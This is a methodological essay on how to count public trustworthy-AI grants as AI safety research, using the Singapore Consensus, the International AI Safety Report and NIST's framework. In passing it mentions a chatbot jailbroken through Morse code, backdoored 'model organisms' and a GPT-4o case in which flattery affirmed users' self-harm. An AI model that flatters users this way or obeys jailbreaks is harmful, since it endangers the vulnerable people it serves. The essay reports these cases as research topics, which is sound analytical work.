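# Using the Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and the NIST AI framework to classify trustworthy-AI grants

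## What it means to classify a grant as AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Trustworthy AI is a related label that public funders use for work on properties such as robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness. The two overlap, and researchers have no agreed rule for separating them. Anyone estimating how much public money goes to AI safety must therefore decide which trustworthy-AI grants to count.

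One award in medical imaging shows the difficulty. DePaul University's *VS Edge Visual Semantic Explanations for Diagnostic Guidance* is a project to build computer-aided diagnosis that radiologists can understand. The researchers propose a neural network that produces visual patterns and example images alongside its diagnosis. They then plan to find out which of these are most informative to radiologists.

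Suppose two analysts are adding up safety spending and reach this award. One counts explainability as part of safety, because a doctor who cannot see why a system flagged a scan will struggle to catch its mistakes, so she includes the award. The other counts only research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so, such as a large language model. He leaves the award out because the DePaul system is for diagnosis from medical images. Both have read the abstract correctly, but they disagree about what "safety" covers. They need a yardstick document, a published text that other people also accept and that they can use to decide what counts as safety research.

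### What a grant record holds

Funding agencies publish a short record of each award. The record for *XAI-TRUST*, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant for explaining clinical AI, lists a title, an abstract, a grant type (R01, the agency's standard research grant) and an amount, $447,621. An analyst totaling funding has to check whether such a figure covers one year or the whole grant. The record for the University of Utah's *Geometry and Topology for Interpretable and Reliable Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, also gives a start date of September 2022 and an estimated end date of August 2026. Utah shares this project with the University of Virginia, and each university holds its own award with its own number, so an analyst could count it as two awards or one project.

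NSF also assigns programme codes to its awards, according to its *Award Search Overview*, so an analyst can search by programme as well as by keyword. UNC's *NSF Award Search* explains that free-text search covers the title, abstract and award number, and returns awards that contain all of the terms entered. The Utah researchers used "interpretable" in their title and the DePaul researchers used "explainable", so a search on either word alone can miss relevant work.

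Grant records have no field for the type of AI system under study, so the analyst has to infer it from the abstract. "Diagnosis" and "chest X-ray" point to a system with one job, but "deep neural network" could describe either a tumour detector or a chatbot. Records also don't usually show how the money is divided among a project's aims. Texas A&M's *Developing novel deep learning technologies for medical image classification* (2023) describes an NSF-funded project in which Tianbao Yang works on making medical image models interpretable and on making their training more efficient. Interpretability is a trustworthy-AI topic and efficient training is ordinary engineering progress, but the description doesn't list how much funding each receives.

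### Coding, codebooks and the unit of classification

Coding means using written rules to assign each grant to categories based on its title, abstract and programme. The codebook contains these rules, along with definitions and example cases. Under an entry for explainability, coders might answer yes if the researchers' stated aims include a method for showing people how a model reached its output, and no if the abstract mentions explanation only as a hoped-for benefit. The entry would also include an example grant for each answer. Without a codebook, an analyst can still produce a total, but nobody else can reproduce it, and a critic cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from the rules or from a mistake in applying them.

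An analyst must also choose whether to classify whole programmes or individual awards. If a whole programme is classified as safety, all of its money counts as safety funding. For example, if a trustworthy-AI programme gives out $20 million in 40 equal awards, and ten of them meet the analyst's definition of safety, classifying each award gives a safety total of $5 million, while classifying the programme as a whole gives either $20 million or nothing.

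Programme-level counting is quick because it needs little more than a list of programmes and budgets, but it misses relevant awards made under other programmes. The Utah project's full title includes "SCH", the abbreviation of NSF's smart-health programme, so an analyst who looked only at programmes with "safe" or "trustworthy" in their names would miss it. Award-level counting finds such projects, but it requires a lot of reading and many small judgements. Some of those judgements will be wrong, though each mistake changes the total by only one grant, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Award-level counting is the better choice for trustworthy AI wherever abstracts are available, because a single programme may fund both a hospital tool and a study of large language models.

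### The components in ordinary words

A trustworthy-AI component is a single property that such programmes fund work on. The definitions below mostly follow *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

- Reliability: the system does its job without failing, for as long as people use it as expected.
- Robustness: it keeps performing well when circumstances change, including in uses nobody planned for.
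- Safety, in NIST's sense: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Security: it withstands attacks such as corrupted training data or theft of the model.
- Transparency: people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs.
- Accountability: some person or organisation answers for what it does.
- Explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached a decision, and what that decision means for them.
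- Privacy: it does not expose personal information, or let others infer it, against people's wishes.
- Fairness: it does not discriminate harmfully against some people or groups.

NIST lists safety as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, but "safety" is also the name of the whole field the analyst is trying to measure. The narrow NIST reading counts work on that characteristic only, and the broad reading counts work on any characteristic on the list. Much of the disagreement over totals comes from this double use of the word.

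### Three candidate yardsticks

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) drew together research proposals for *Singapore Consensus* and put them to more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated the agenda in July 2026, after a second meeting that May. The writers address scientists, developers and policymakers, and want more investment in the problems on their list. They hope that the consensus "can inform research funding", which is the closest any of the three documents comes to discussing grants. That hope concerns where future money should go, rather than how to classify grants already made.

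The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence for policymakers. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. It makes no specific policy recommendations. The report covers a topic because there is evidence about a risk or a safeguard, whether or not anyone should fund more research on it.

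NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US Congress called for in a 2020 law, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. A bank could use it to vet a credit-scoring model. It is written for readers who want to know what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, so it describes the properties of AI systems and management practices and does not rank research problems. NIST is now revising it.

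The Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and the NIST AI framework were not written to classify grants, so an analyst who uses them for that purpose has to add what they leave out. All three are also still being revised. If an analyst justifies a total by citing "the Singapore Consensus" without a year, readers can't tell which of its two editions was used.

### Four questions to settle before coding

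The analyst must answer four questions before classifying any grant, using the framework's answers where it has them and otherwise choosing and recording their own.

Before considering a grant's topic, a classifier must decide whether the grant concerns the kind of AI system that the chosen framework covers. Casper and Mindermann cover general-purpose AI and exclude narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. NIST's definition covers any engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes diagnostic classifiers. The two analysts disagreed about the DePaul award on this test of scope. Some awards are hard to place because they involve both kinds of system. For example, NSF funds a project that uses vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that handle both images and text, to make narrow medical-imaging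 models easier to interpret. This award would be included if the abstract only had to mention a large model, but probably excluded if the test were applied to the system the researchers are trying to make trustworthy.

To decide which properties or harms count, the analyst looks for each listed component in the document. Matching words is not enough, because the same word can mean different things in different documents. NIST lists adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a system fail, among security concerns, while Tegmark and colleagues treat resistance to them as robustness. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. Tegmark and colleagues use it for methods that trace a model's behaviour to features of its input, and they call the study of internal workings "mechanistic interpretability". A grant to study what happens inside a neural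 network could therefore be classed as explainability under NIST's usage and interpretability under Tegmark and colleagues'. Codebook definitions should be based on what the researchers do.

A grant can pay for a new technique, a measurement of social effects, a policy study, a training course or the use of an existing tool in a clinic. Casper and Mindermann cover only technical research and leave out AI policy research. They also want work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". This distinction is hard to apply when the same improvement does both. The DePaul researchers, for example, want their system to be explainable and accurate. Greater accuracy makes the system more capable, but NIST also lists accuracy as a contributor to trustworthiness.

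Finally, some grants fit two categories. The Utah title contains both "interpretable" and "reliable". If both components count as safety, the overall total is unaffected as long as the analyst adds the money once, and only the breakdown by component needs a rule. The Texas A&M project is harder to count because one of its aims may qualify as safety and the other probably does not. The analyst can include the full amount, include it only when the safety aim is the main one, or split it by a fixed share. For a $600,000 award with two equal aims, this choice can change the total by up to $600,000. The three documents offer little help. Tegmark and colleagues note that their own research areas overlap, and that a filter for blocking questions about bioweapons can fall into different areas depending on how "the system" is defined. Such overlap is harmless in a research agenda, but it can lead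 an analyst adding up grants to count the same money twice.

### Placement codes

The analyst gives each component one of four placement codes for each document, so that someone else can check the answer to the question about properties.

"Research topic" means that the document lists work on the component as research to do. Explainability has this code in the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which gives it its own entry, reports that current tools are often unreliable, and calls for better ones.

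"Harm only" means that the component appears as a harm to measure or manage, without research on the property itself. For example, the 2025 Singapore Consensus lists privacy among the impacts for field tests to examine, along with labour, misinformation and mental health. A grant to study how chatbots affect users' privacy would match that text well, but a grant to invent a new method of training models on encrypted records would match it poorly.

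"Implied" is for a component that has no entry of its own but falls within something the source describes. In the 2026 edition, the part on understanding AI behaviour no longer has an explainability entry, but Casper and Mindermann still include techniques for looking inside a system to understand why it behaves as it does. Explaining a model's outputs arguably falls under that description. This is the weakest code because two careful readers can disagree about what a passage implies, so the codebook should quote the passage each time.

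A component is coded "not named" if a document treats it neither as a topic nor as a harm. Fairness gets this code in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, judging by the report's statement of scope, which mentions fairness as one of the broader concerns that other assessments cover. The table of contents also lists no chapter on fairness. A mention that puts a component out of scope should not raise its code. If a coder finds that a chapter discusses biased outputs as a harm, the code should move up to "harm only".

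A placement code describes a component's standing in a document but does not determine whether a particular grant counts as AI safety research. For example, an analyst who applies the general-purpose scope condition will exclude the DePaul award, even though it concerns a component with the strongest code under the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

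## What the Singapore Consensus counts as AI safety research

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) opens by describing safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". Song and Xue are listed first on the planning committee for this edition, and Tegmark and Mindermann coordinated the writing. An analyst who read only the opening sentence would count almost every trustworthy-AI grant as safety research, including the DePaul project on explainable diagnosis, a study of bias in hiring software, and a new way to keep medical records private.

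The opening sentence is a weak basis for a rule, though. The glossary defines 15 terms, from "specification" to "artificial superintelligence", but not "safe" or "trustworthy", and *The Singapore Consensus* does not claim that its definitions are better than others. The organisers describe the goal differently on their web page, Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, where they want AI to be "safe, reliable and beneficial". The paragraph on scope, two pages after the opening sentence, is far more useful for deciding which grants count.

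### Who agreed to what

Eight researchers on the planning committee prepared a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending the April 2025 conference. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to keep the points that a varied group of researchers broadly agreed on. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government AI institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. All of them spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

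The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas and reviews, including a survey of trustworthy AI and NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The committee did not list NIST's general risk framework among its sources. The organisers call the result a living document and still invite comments.

### The scope conditions

Both the 2025 and 2026 editions leave out research on AI policy, though Song and colleagues argue that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safe AI. An analyst who applies the Consensus will still have to exclude a grant on liability law for AI companies, and should note the exclusion beside the total.

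The Singapore Consensus focuses "primarily" on general-purpose AI and uses "AI systems" to mean general-purpose systems throughout. These include chatbots, models that handle images, audio or robotic actions, and agents that plan and act on their own, for example by controlling a computer. "Primarily" leaves room for exceptions, but the paper doesn't name any. It mentions narrow systems mostly for comparison, giving AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a robotic lawn mower as examples of AI that is easy to control. The safest reading is that a grant must study general-purpose AI to count, which rules out one on a single-purpose diagnostic model, whichever property the researchers study.

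The Singapore Consensus requires that research make AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", and the word "merely" allows for work that does both. For example, the Consensus lists research on truthfulness (2.2.3), although a chatbot that makes fewer false statements is also a better product. A coder can therefore include a project that raises performance, provided that a stated aim is to make the system safer or more trustworthy.

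### The three areas of the 2025 edition

The agenda has three areas: risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment (section 1) is research on how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes audits and benchmarks (1.1) and ways to measure and forecast effects on society (1.2), such as "uplift studies", in which researchers compare how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system. Secure evaluation infrastructure (1.3) would let outside auditors test a model without getting hold of its parameters, and without the developer knowing which tests they run. System safety (1.4) concerns the organisation around a model, for example whether a worrying test result reaches senior managers. The remaining parts cover the science of measurement (1.5), tests for dangerous capabilities (1.6) and the risk that people lose control of an AI system (1.7).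 To show why testing needs work, the Singapore Consensus cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after the system was released.

Development (section 2) follows the order of an engineering project. Researchers first specify what they want the system to do (2.1), which is difficult. For example, a chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to flatter their opinions. They then build the system (2.2), which includes work on training data, robustness, truthfulness, editing a model's knowledge, limiting hazardous capabilities and designs with mathematical guarantees. Finally, they verify that the system meets the specification (2.3) by attacking it, proving that it has certain properties or examining its internal workings. They can also test whether a safety method can find flaws by trying it on "model organisms", which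 are models in which they have deliberately planted one, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

Control (section 3) covers what people do once a system exists. For a single system (3.1), that means monitoring, off-switches, human overrides and ways to supervise AI that might resist supervision. For the wider ecosystem (3.2), it means tracing AI-generated content, models and computing hardware. A closing paragraph on societal resilience (3.3) discusses how institutions could withstand disruption.

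### Where a content filter belongs

In the caption to a Venn diagram, Song and colleagues use the bioweapons filter as their example of overlap between areas. They place the filter in Area 2 if "the system" means the language model alone, and in Area 1 if it includes the filter.

These numbers don't match the definitions of the areas. Area 1 is risk assessment, and a filter that blocks questions is not a method of assessing risk. According to the same caption, people make a system behave as desired through its design (Area 2) and through control afterwards (Area 3), and the two areas overlap because people disagree about what belongs to the system. A filter inside the system therefore belongs in Area 2, and a filter outside it belongs in Area 3. Both numbers in the example are one too low, possibly because the areas were renumbered and the caption was not updated.

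Even with the numbers corrected, a coder could assign a chatbot's content filter to either development or control. The glossary includes content filters among the components of an AI system, which points to development. The part on conventional monitoring (3.1.1) describes a classifier that screens a chatbot's answers before users see them as a monitoring tool, which points to control. The Singapore Consensus reserves section 2 for the development phase and section 3 for techniques that people use during and after deployment. Because these filters work while people are using the chatbot, a codebook can assign them all to control. That choice changes only the breakdown by area, since the grant counts as safety research either way.

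### Placing the components in the 2025 edition

The Singapore Consensus counts robustness as a research topic (2.2.2, 2.3.1). It defines a robust system as one that keeps behaving as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail. Section 2.2.2 lists three problems. The first is making models that resist harmful prompts. The second is making models that resist tampering by people who can download and retrain them; current safeguards often fail after a few dozen steps of retraining. The third is distillation, in which someone trains a copy by imitating a model's outputs. Section 2.3.1 calls for better ways to attack systems to find their weaknesses, and for tests of what happens when many AI agents interact.

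Much of this would count as security under NIST's definitions. Song and colleagues put "security" in brackets after the name of their adversarial testing topic, and they recommend defences against distillation to secure closed models. Under containment (3.1.3) they add protection against outsiders seeking unauthorised access to a model. Security is also a research topic, so the codebook needs a rule for whether a grant on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) goes under robustness or security in the breakdown.

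The Singapore Consensus lists both explainability and interpretability as research topics (2.3.3). Song and colleagues value explainability for diagnosing errors and working out who is accountable when a system fails. Interpretability is broader and includes studying a network's internal workings, checking whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer, and tracing behaviour back to examples in the training data.

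The Singapore Consensus also covers safety in NIST's sense. It calls for testing AI systems for chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge that could help an attacker (1.6) and for methods of building systems without hazardous capabilities (2.2.5).

Reliability appears in the title of section 2 but has no entry of its own. It is coded "implied" because work on false statements (2.2.3) and on checking that a system meets its specification (2.3) comes close to it. Transparency is also coded "implied". The Singapore Consensus proposes labelling AI-generated content and recording what AI agents do (3.2), both of which give people information about a system and its outputs, but it doesn't present transparency to users as a research problem.

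The Singapore Consensus mentions accountability in two places, each time as a benefit of other research. Explainability tools can help determine who is accountable for a failure (2.3.3), and logs of what agents do can improve accountability after incidents (3.2). Research on logging develops the means of holding someone to account, which supports the code "implied". Who should be legally responsible for harm is a policy question, which the scope conditions exclude.

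Privacy is "harm only" because the Singapore Consensus lists it among the impacts for field tests to examine (1.2.1). Privacy is also a constraint on usage monitoring (3.2), where the Consensus lists preserving it as one of the difficulties of collecting data on how people use AI. A grant to develop privacy-preserving monitoring of chatbot use would fit section 3.2, though mainly as monitoring research.

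Fairness has the least support. A search of the main text finds two uses of "bias", both technical. One refers to the numerical "biases" that accompany a network's weights, and the other to statistical quirks in generated text that help identify the model that wrote it. The search finds no use of "discrimination" and one of "inequality", in the same list of impacts as privacy (1.2.1).

The passage on balancing competing preferences (2.1.2) looks more promising. Song and colleagues observe that people disagree about how AI should behave and suggest borrowing from voting and from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. A fair procedure for settling such disagreements is a kind of fairness, but it concerns whose wishes a system should follow. Fairness in trustworthy-AI programmes usually concerns whether a system treats some groups worse than others, and a majority vote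 among users could even produce a system that disadvantages a minority. Another entry in 2.1.2 covers how a specification can respect the law, which includes laws against discrimination, but reading fairness into that entry would stretch its meaning.

Fairness is therefore best coded as "harm only", because section 1.2.1 mentions "inequality". A study of whether chatbots widen gaps in income or schooling would match the text, but a method for removing racial bias from a model's outputs would not. A stricter coder who treats economic inequality and discrimination as separate would choose "not named", so the codebook should record which word the decision is based on.

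### What changed in July 2026

More than 100 people from 13 countries discussed the draft of the second edition in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. The full text (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists the 14 members of the steering committee first. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers, together with Oskar Galeev of the research organisation Concordia AI. Bengio's International AI Safety Report is a separate document.

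The introduction to the 2025 Singapore Consensus equated "safe" with "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", but the later edition drops that sentence. The three adjectives still appear on its cover and in the title of section 2, as a description of the goal. An analyst who wants to use that definition to count all trustworthy-AI grants as safety research can therefore cite only the 2025 edition.

The scope conditions are the same as in the first edition, except that Bengio and colleagues now explicitly exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars, an exclusion the first edition only implied. They still use self-driving cars as an example of how systems that are safe alone can fail together (2.3.1), so a coder shouldn't treat an example as evidence that a system is in scope. They also ask whether general-purpose vision models could help people misuse autonomous drones (1.1). That research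 would study the general-purpose model, although the harm would come from the drone.

**Societal resilience** is a new fourth area in the 2026 edition, up from a single paragraph at the end of the control section in 2025. The 2026 Singapore Consensus argues that growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention alone is not enough. The new section covers ecosystem monitoring (4.1, moved from the control section), incident response (4.2) and infrastructure for AI agents (4.3). As a result, a grant on watermarking AI-generated images belongs to control under the 2025 edition and to societal resilience under the 2026 edition. Totals by area are not comparable between the two editions unless the analyst recodes the older grants.

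The fourth area is also hard to fit within the scope conditions. The Singapore Consensus still limits its scope to technical research, but it includes improving the public's AI literacy among the goals of 4.2 and calls resilience an interdisciplinary effort. In 4.3 it discusses new market rules and reputation systems for AI agents. These topics are close to policy and social science, so a codebook needs an explicit rule for what to include. One reasonable rule is to include the design of a technical mechanism, such as an identity credential for agents, and to exclude a study of which law should require it.

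Some of the new priorities can be pursued without AI. For example, Casper and Mindermann recommend screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA to guard against AI-assisted biological attacks, and a laboratory could improve that screening without using a language model. A grant for this work would match a listed priority but fail the general-purpose condition. Applying the scope test first, as with every other topic, avoids counting all of biosecurity in the AI safety total.

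**Child safety and mental health.** The lead writers added a policy note that sorts the research priorities into seven areas, two of which had little presence in the first edition. On child safety, they recommend shared filters to remove abuse material from training data, methods to remove a model's ability to "undress" people in photographs, tools to detect fake images, and studies of how often such harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that the number of realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. They also cite a Unicef figure that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes within a year. The policy note describes the science in this area as fairly mature and the adoption of common standards as the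 main obstacle. A coder will therefore meet projects that deploy existing tools, and will have to decide whether deployment counts as research.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus listed mental health among the impacts to measure. The current version sets mental health priorities under several headings: preventing models from reinforcing users' harmful beliefs (2.1), running trials that expand gradually, as clinical drug trials do (1.3), and monitoring to identify vulnerable users (4.1). It cites a case from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so flattering that it affirmed self-harm in some users. Health agencies may fund such research without calling it trustworthy AI, so a search limited to trustworthy-AI programmes can miss it. A study of whether a general chatbot worsens delusions would fit the agenda, but a project to build a therapy chatbot would need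 more than a mental health subject to qualify.

Casper and Mindermann offer the seven-area note to inform research funding, technical standards and international coordination. Five of the seven areas are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, AI agents in the economy, models whose weights anyone can download, and loss of control. None of the seven focuses on privacy, fairness or explainability. The note lists what its contributors consider urgent, so a topic's absence is better evidence that they consider it less urgent than that it falls outside the field. Bengio and colleagues also report in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to rank the priorities.

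The 2026 edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, including auditability, legibility and human oversight, and describes industry practice and government guidance on each. Classifying grants by the companion report would bring in organisational practices that the main report's scope paragraph leaves out, so the codes below are based only on the main report.

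### Recoding the components

| Component | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Implied (2.2.3, 2.3) | Research topic (1.1) |
| Robustness | Research topic (2.2.2, 2.3.1) | Research topic (2.2.4, 2.3.1) |
| Safety, in NIST's sense | Research topic (1.6, 2.2.5) | Research topic (1.1, 2.2.3) |
| Security | Research topic (2.2.2, 2.3.1, 3.1.3) | Research topic (2.2.4, 2.2.5) |
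| Transparency | Implied (3.2) | Implied (4.1) |
| Accountability | Implied (2.3.3, 3.2) | Implied (1.1, 4.1) |
| Explainability | Research topic (2.3.3) | Implied (2.3.3) |
| Interpretability | Research topic (2.3.3) | Research topic (2.3.3) |
| Privacy | Harm only (1.2.1, 3.2) | Harm only (1.3, 4.1) |
| Fairness | Harm only (1.2.1) | Harm only (1.3, 2.1) |

Two codes change. Reliability moves up because Bengio and colleagues report consistent gaps between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and what they do reliably in practice. They list closing such gaps as a research challenge (1.1).

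Explainability moves down because it no longer has its own entry. Section 2.3.3 now covers the study of internal workings and a newer approach that borrows experimental methods from psychology. The rest of the old interpretability section is now in 2.2.1 (tracing behaviour to training data) and 3.1 (checking a model's written reasoning). An analyst who counts only grants that match 2.3.3 will therefore find less interpretability research under the 2026 edition than under the 2025 one, even if funders have changed nothing. The 2026 edition is also more cautious about the field. It says it is unclear how much practical value the study of internal workings adds over simpler methods, and it makes answering that question the main goal of that research.

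Robustness and security keep their codes, but their contents have changed. The entry on robustness (2.2.4) now deals with deliberate attacks. One cited competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI products. Tampering has moved to the new part on open-weight models (2.2.5). The most encouraging result there came from filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data, which made the model over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than the usual methods, which developers apply after the initial training. The 2025 entry on distillation has no counterpart, so a grant on preventing distillation qualifies only under the general heading of security.

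Accountability remains implied. The Singapore Consensus calls for audits that offer meaningful accountability (1.1) and describes ecosystem monitoring as a foundation for it (4.1), but it no longer has a separate entry on logging. Transparency is a borderline case. The start of section 2 lists "transparency infrastructure" as an avenue for research into why companies fail to apply known safeguards. That concerns what outsiders can learn about a company, while NIST's characteristic concerns what people can learn about a system. A coder who considers the two inseparable could raise the code to "research topic".

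The Singapore Consensus mentions privacy in section 3.1, which explains that secure hardware can prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents to the company that runs the machines. It calls for research on making this hardware efficient and getting it into use, so a grant on the technology would count as monitoring research and privacy stays "harm only". The entry on user monitoring (section 4.1) recommends that companies watch for users in psychological difficulty. It discusses false alarms and evasion, but not the users' privacy.

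The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives firmer evidence on fairness than the 2025 edition, though the code is the same. It still lists "inequality" among the impacts to measure (1.3), and adds that such studies should consider under-represented people, including the billions who don't use generative AI. More tellingly, in 2.1, on building systems that accommodate different viewpoints, it warns against "pluralism washing", meaning that such techniques fail to address, and can distract from, deeper problems of "systematic biases" and social power. The Consensus recognises bias as a real problem in AI, but it doesn't list a technical method for removing it as research to do. A grant for a debiasing algorithm, even one for a large language model, would therefore pass the scope test but match no entry in the 2026 agenda.

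## What the International AI Safety Report covers, and what it dropped in 2026

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a section that reviews methods for reducing bias. The February 2026 edition deliberately omits this section, as a footnote confirms, so a grant for removing bias from a large language model matches only the 2025 edition.

The Report reviews risks and safeguards rather than research priorities, so a coder also has to translate each risk into a research topic before using the Report to classify a grant.

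### Who writes it

An interim version of the Report came out in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out the following January. The first edition drew on 96 experts and the second on more than 100. Governments nominate the advisory panel, but the writers decide what goes into the text, and Bengio has final responsibility for it.

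Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition, including the United States, which chose a Department of Commerce official. In a summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 countries for the second edition, and the United States is the one missing. An analyst coding NSF or NIH grants can therefore say that a US nominee advised on the first edition, but can't say so of the second.

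Britain runs the Report's secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In January 2025 the British technology ministry, DSIT (2025), promised to keep providing the secretariat until the Report had a long-term international home. The series has since moved to its own website, so the government's page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) now carries a withdrawal notice. The notice concerns the file's location, and analysts can still cite that edition.

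### Which AI systems count

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report cover general-purpose AI, so the DePaul award on explainable diagnosis is out of scope, as it is under the Singapore Consensus. But the report and the Consensus set different limits on scope. The 2025 edition (Bengio et al.) counts a model as general-purpose even after someone has adapted it to a narrower set of tasks, and it includes any system built on such a model. A hospital tool made by retraining a large language model on clinical notes would therefore be in scope.

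The 2026 International AI Safety Report names AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as an example of general-purpose AI because people can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The 2025 Singapore Consensus uses AlphaFold as an example of a narrow system. A grant on safeguards for protein models can therefore be in scope for one document and out of scope for the other.

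The 2025 edition focuses on models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. A strict reading would exclude a grant to researchers who experiment on a small open model because they can't afford a larger one. But the report describes this only as its focus, so a codebook can include the grant if the researchers expect their results to carry over to leading models.

The International AI Safety Report's bias section uses evidence about narrow systems, such as facial recognition and software that predicts reoffending, but the introduction puts risks from narrow AI out of scope. A grant on bias in facial recognition therefore doesn't qualify just because the problem appears in the bias section.

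### The two editions side by side

Both editions sort risks into three categories. Malicious use means someone uses AI to do harm. Malfunctions are harms nobody intended, and systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society.

| Part | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use (2.1) | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
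| Malfunctions (2.2) | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks (2.3) | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |
| Risk management (3) | Overview; general challenges; risk assessment; training more trustworthy models; monitoring and intervention; technical methods for privacy | Technical and institutional challenges; risk management practices; technical safeguards and monitoring; open-weight models; societal resilience |

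A footnote in the 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of issues that only the earlier edition addressed. The tables of contents show that the 2026 edition also dropped the sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration. It added a section on human autonomy, leaving eight risk sections, down from 13.

The 2026 report still covers some social harms alongside technical ones. It keeps labour markets, and its new section on autonomy deals with people who lose critical thinking skills by relying on AI, or who grow lonelier while using companion apps.

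The chapter on managing risks became broader at the same time. In 2025 its title limited it to technical approaches. The 2026 chapter also covers institutions and societal resilience, which includes strengthening critical infrastructure. A project to protect a power grid from attack could match that passage without involving AI. The Singapore Consensus created the same problem with its new fourth area.

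### Why the writers narrowed the scope

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues chose this focus after a long consultation, for two reasons. The first is that scientific understanding is most limited at the frontier. Policymakers who act early there may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and think a rigorous review is especially valuable where the dilemma is most severe.

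The second reason is that other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examine the wider concerns. The declaration governments issued at Bletchley Park mentioned both particular risks from frontier AI and broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The 2026 report covers only the frontier risks.

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the cuts very well. The 2025 edition lists biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms, but it also reports that the scale of the privacy problem is hard to know, that researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations, and that some violations can stay hidden for a long time. If uncertainty were the only reason to keep a topic, privacy would have had a fair claim to stay. The division of labour with other bodies explains more of the change.

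"Emerging" also doesn't mean "hypothetical". The 2026 edition still covers scams, fraud and non-consensual sexual images, all of which have documented victims.

An analyst can leave out a bias grant because the 2026 edition doesn't cover bias. But given these reasons, she can't cite the edition as expert opinion that bias research falls outside AI safety, because it doesn't argue that.

### Bias and privacy in the 2025 edition

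The 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) classifies bias as a malfunction (section 2.2.2). According to the report, general-purpose systems frequently show biases, including about race, gender, age, disability and political opinion. It describes how developers can reduce bias by balancing the data before training, changing the training process or the model's design, or correcting the outputs afterwards.

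None of these debiasing methods is reliable, and a correction can cause new errors. The report gives the example of images from Google's Gemini that showed women of colour as US senators in the 1800s, possibly because of an attempt to make its pictures more diverse. It also discusses mathematical results suggesting that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Other researchers reply that, in practice, a system can largely meet several definitions, often without losing much accuracy. The section lists open problems, such as how to measure bias and how well the methods work in real-world systems, so a grant for a new debiasing method fits it closely.

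The report covers privacy twice, first as a systemic risk (2.3.5) and then in a section on technical methods (3.4.3), one of only three sections on risk mitigation and monitoring. The methods include removing personal information from training data, running models on a user's own phone, and computing on data that stays encrypted. They also include "differential privacy", in which developers add carefully measured noise during training so that the model learns little about any one person. The encryption methods work for small models but need too much computing power for the largest ones, and the report calls for more work on scaling them up.

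The Singapore Consensus has no equivalent of section 3.4.3 of the International AI Safety Report. A grant to train models on encrypted records fits the Consensus poorly, but it fits section 3.4.3 well if the researchers are working on general-purpose models.

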